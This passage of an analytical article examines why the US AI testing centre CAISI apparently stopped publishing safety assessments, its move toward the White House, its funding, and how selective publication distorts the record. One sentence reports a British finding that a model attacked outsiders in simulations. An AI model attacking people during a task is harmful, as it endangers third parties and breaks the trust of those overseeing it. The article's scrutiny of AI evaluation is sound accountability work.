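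Khanna's letter made a narrower complaint than AP's, about propaganda and censorship, which CAISI had measured in DeepSeek's models in 2025. According to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), Khanna cited reporting that the centre had stopped publishing information on content manipulation. The centre could have dropped this measure and still published its other results. AP wrote that Congress began asking in August why the centre's safety reports had stopped, which may partly refer to Khanna's letter, although Budd had asked about the wider halt in June.

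AP may also have been referring to the lack of new model assessments since 17 September, a gap of seven weeks when the story appeared and 11 weeks by early December. CAISI had gone longer than that between assessments before June, so the gap alone doesn't prove that anyone ordered a halt.

Testing itself probably continued. Two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models and doing research. The public doesn't know whether the centre wrote assessments of American models that officials suppressed, whether the June pause is still in force, or who now approves publication. The administration could answer all three questions without revealing anything about a model's weaknesses.

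### Closer to the White House

AP also reported, citing two former government officials, that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters had reported in October that officials from the centre were to move to that office, so the two accounts of the change differ in detail. When asked about the centre, the White House gave a general statement about the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned.

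According to the AP story on ABC News, some critics worry that the executive branch might be politicising decisions on matters from cyber security to biological weapons, and that someone might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did, because they can't compare a published report with the testers' draft.

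Others see an advantage in the move, because working closely with the White House may bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The events of June give this argument some support. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the government forced it offline, but that the results had little influence on the decision. People close to the president, such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, mattered more, so testers who can reach them directly have a better chance of being heard.

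The case for more money is less certain, because Congress controls most of the centre's funding. AP put the centre's allocation at $10 million. Transformer's figure is about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would raise the funding to $20 million, and a draft by two House members would authorise $100 million. White House support could help either proposal, but the centre might lose votes from the other party if it seemed to take political orders.

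AISI's example suggests that a tester can have influence in government and still publish openly. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, yet AISI publishes results that embarrass American developers and sometimes AISI itself. But no law guarantees AISI's freedom to publish either, so that freedom depends on ministers continuing to see openness as useful.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would help by writing the American centre's role into statute, making that role harder for a president to abolish. Yet the Pentagon's testing office has had legal duties since the 1980s, and the Pentagon still ended the office's public reports in 2026. To protect publication, a law would have to set a deadline, list the permitted reasons for withholding a result and give someone outside the White House the final decision.

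### How accurate reports can add up to a misleading record

Suppose a centre tests ten American and ten Chinese models and finds a serious weakness in three of each. If it publishes only the Chinese results, readers will learn of serious weaknesses in three Chinese models and in no American ones. Every published report could be accurate, and readers would still get a false idea of how the two countries' models compare.

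The same thing happens if a tester prefers alarming results to dull ones. Let p be the true share of models with a serious weakness, q₁ the chance that the tester publishes a report that finds one, and q₀ the chance that it publishes a report that finds none. The share of published reports that describe a weakness is then

pq₁ / (pq₁ + (1 − p)q₀)

If 30% of all reports are alarming, and the tester publishes 90% of the alarming reports and 30% of the reassuring ones, then 56% of the published reports will be alarming. A government that wanted to reassure people could reverse the two rates and lower that share to 12.5%. If the two rates are equal, the published share matches the true share, even if the tester publishes only a small part of its work.

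The American record is less one-sided than the example with 20 models suggests, because CAISI's reports on Chinese models include American scores for comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment showed that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview were much better at solving hacking puzzles, which is a reason for concern about American AI. But the comparisons cover only the tests CAISI chose for that report, and readers learn little from them about weaknesses it found in American models before release.

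Developers' own documents don't fill this gap. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The public can't tell whether CAISI found nothing, which would be a reason to doubt its testing, or whether the companies kept its findings private.

The imbalance could have arisen without a political decision, because CAISI needs no agreement to report on a Chinese open-weight model, while its agreements with American developers may limit what it discloses. But AISI also depends on voluntary access, and it still published its finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulations. British reports therefore supply much of the information on American models that is missing from American reports. They can do so only while AISI has access to those models, which is another reason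 the White House's request in September to delay British testing mattered.

Dropping a measure can mislead in a similar way. If the centre stops publishing results on Chinese propaganda, a reader can't tell whether newer models have improved or the testers have stopped testing for it. There may be a good reason to drop the measure, such as a decision to concentrate on security, but the centre would have to state it.

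Although the index in the Protect Democracy case was frustrating, a testing body could publish a similar list of its own assessments, giving the date, the developer, the risks tested and the reason for withholding any result. It could leave a model off the list until release to protect the developer's plans. Readers still wouldn't know the withheld results, but they could see how many there were and whether they all concerned one country's companies.
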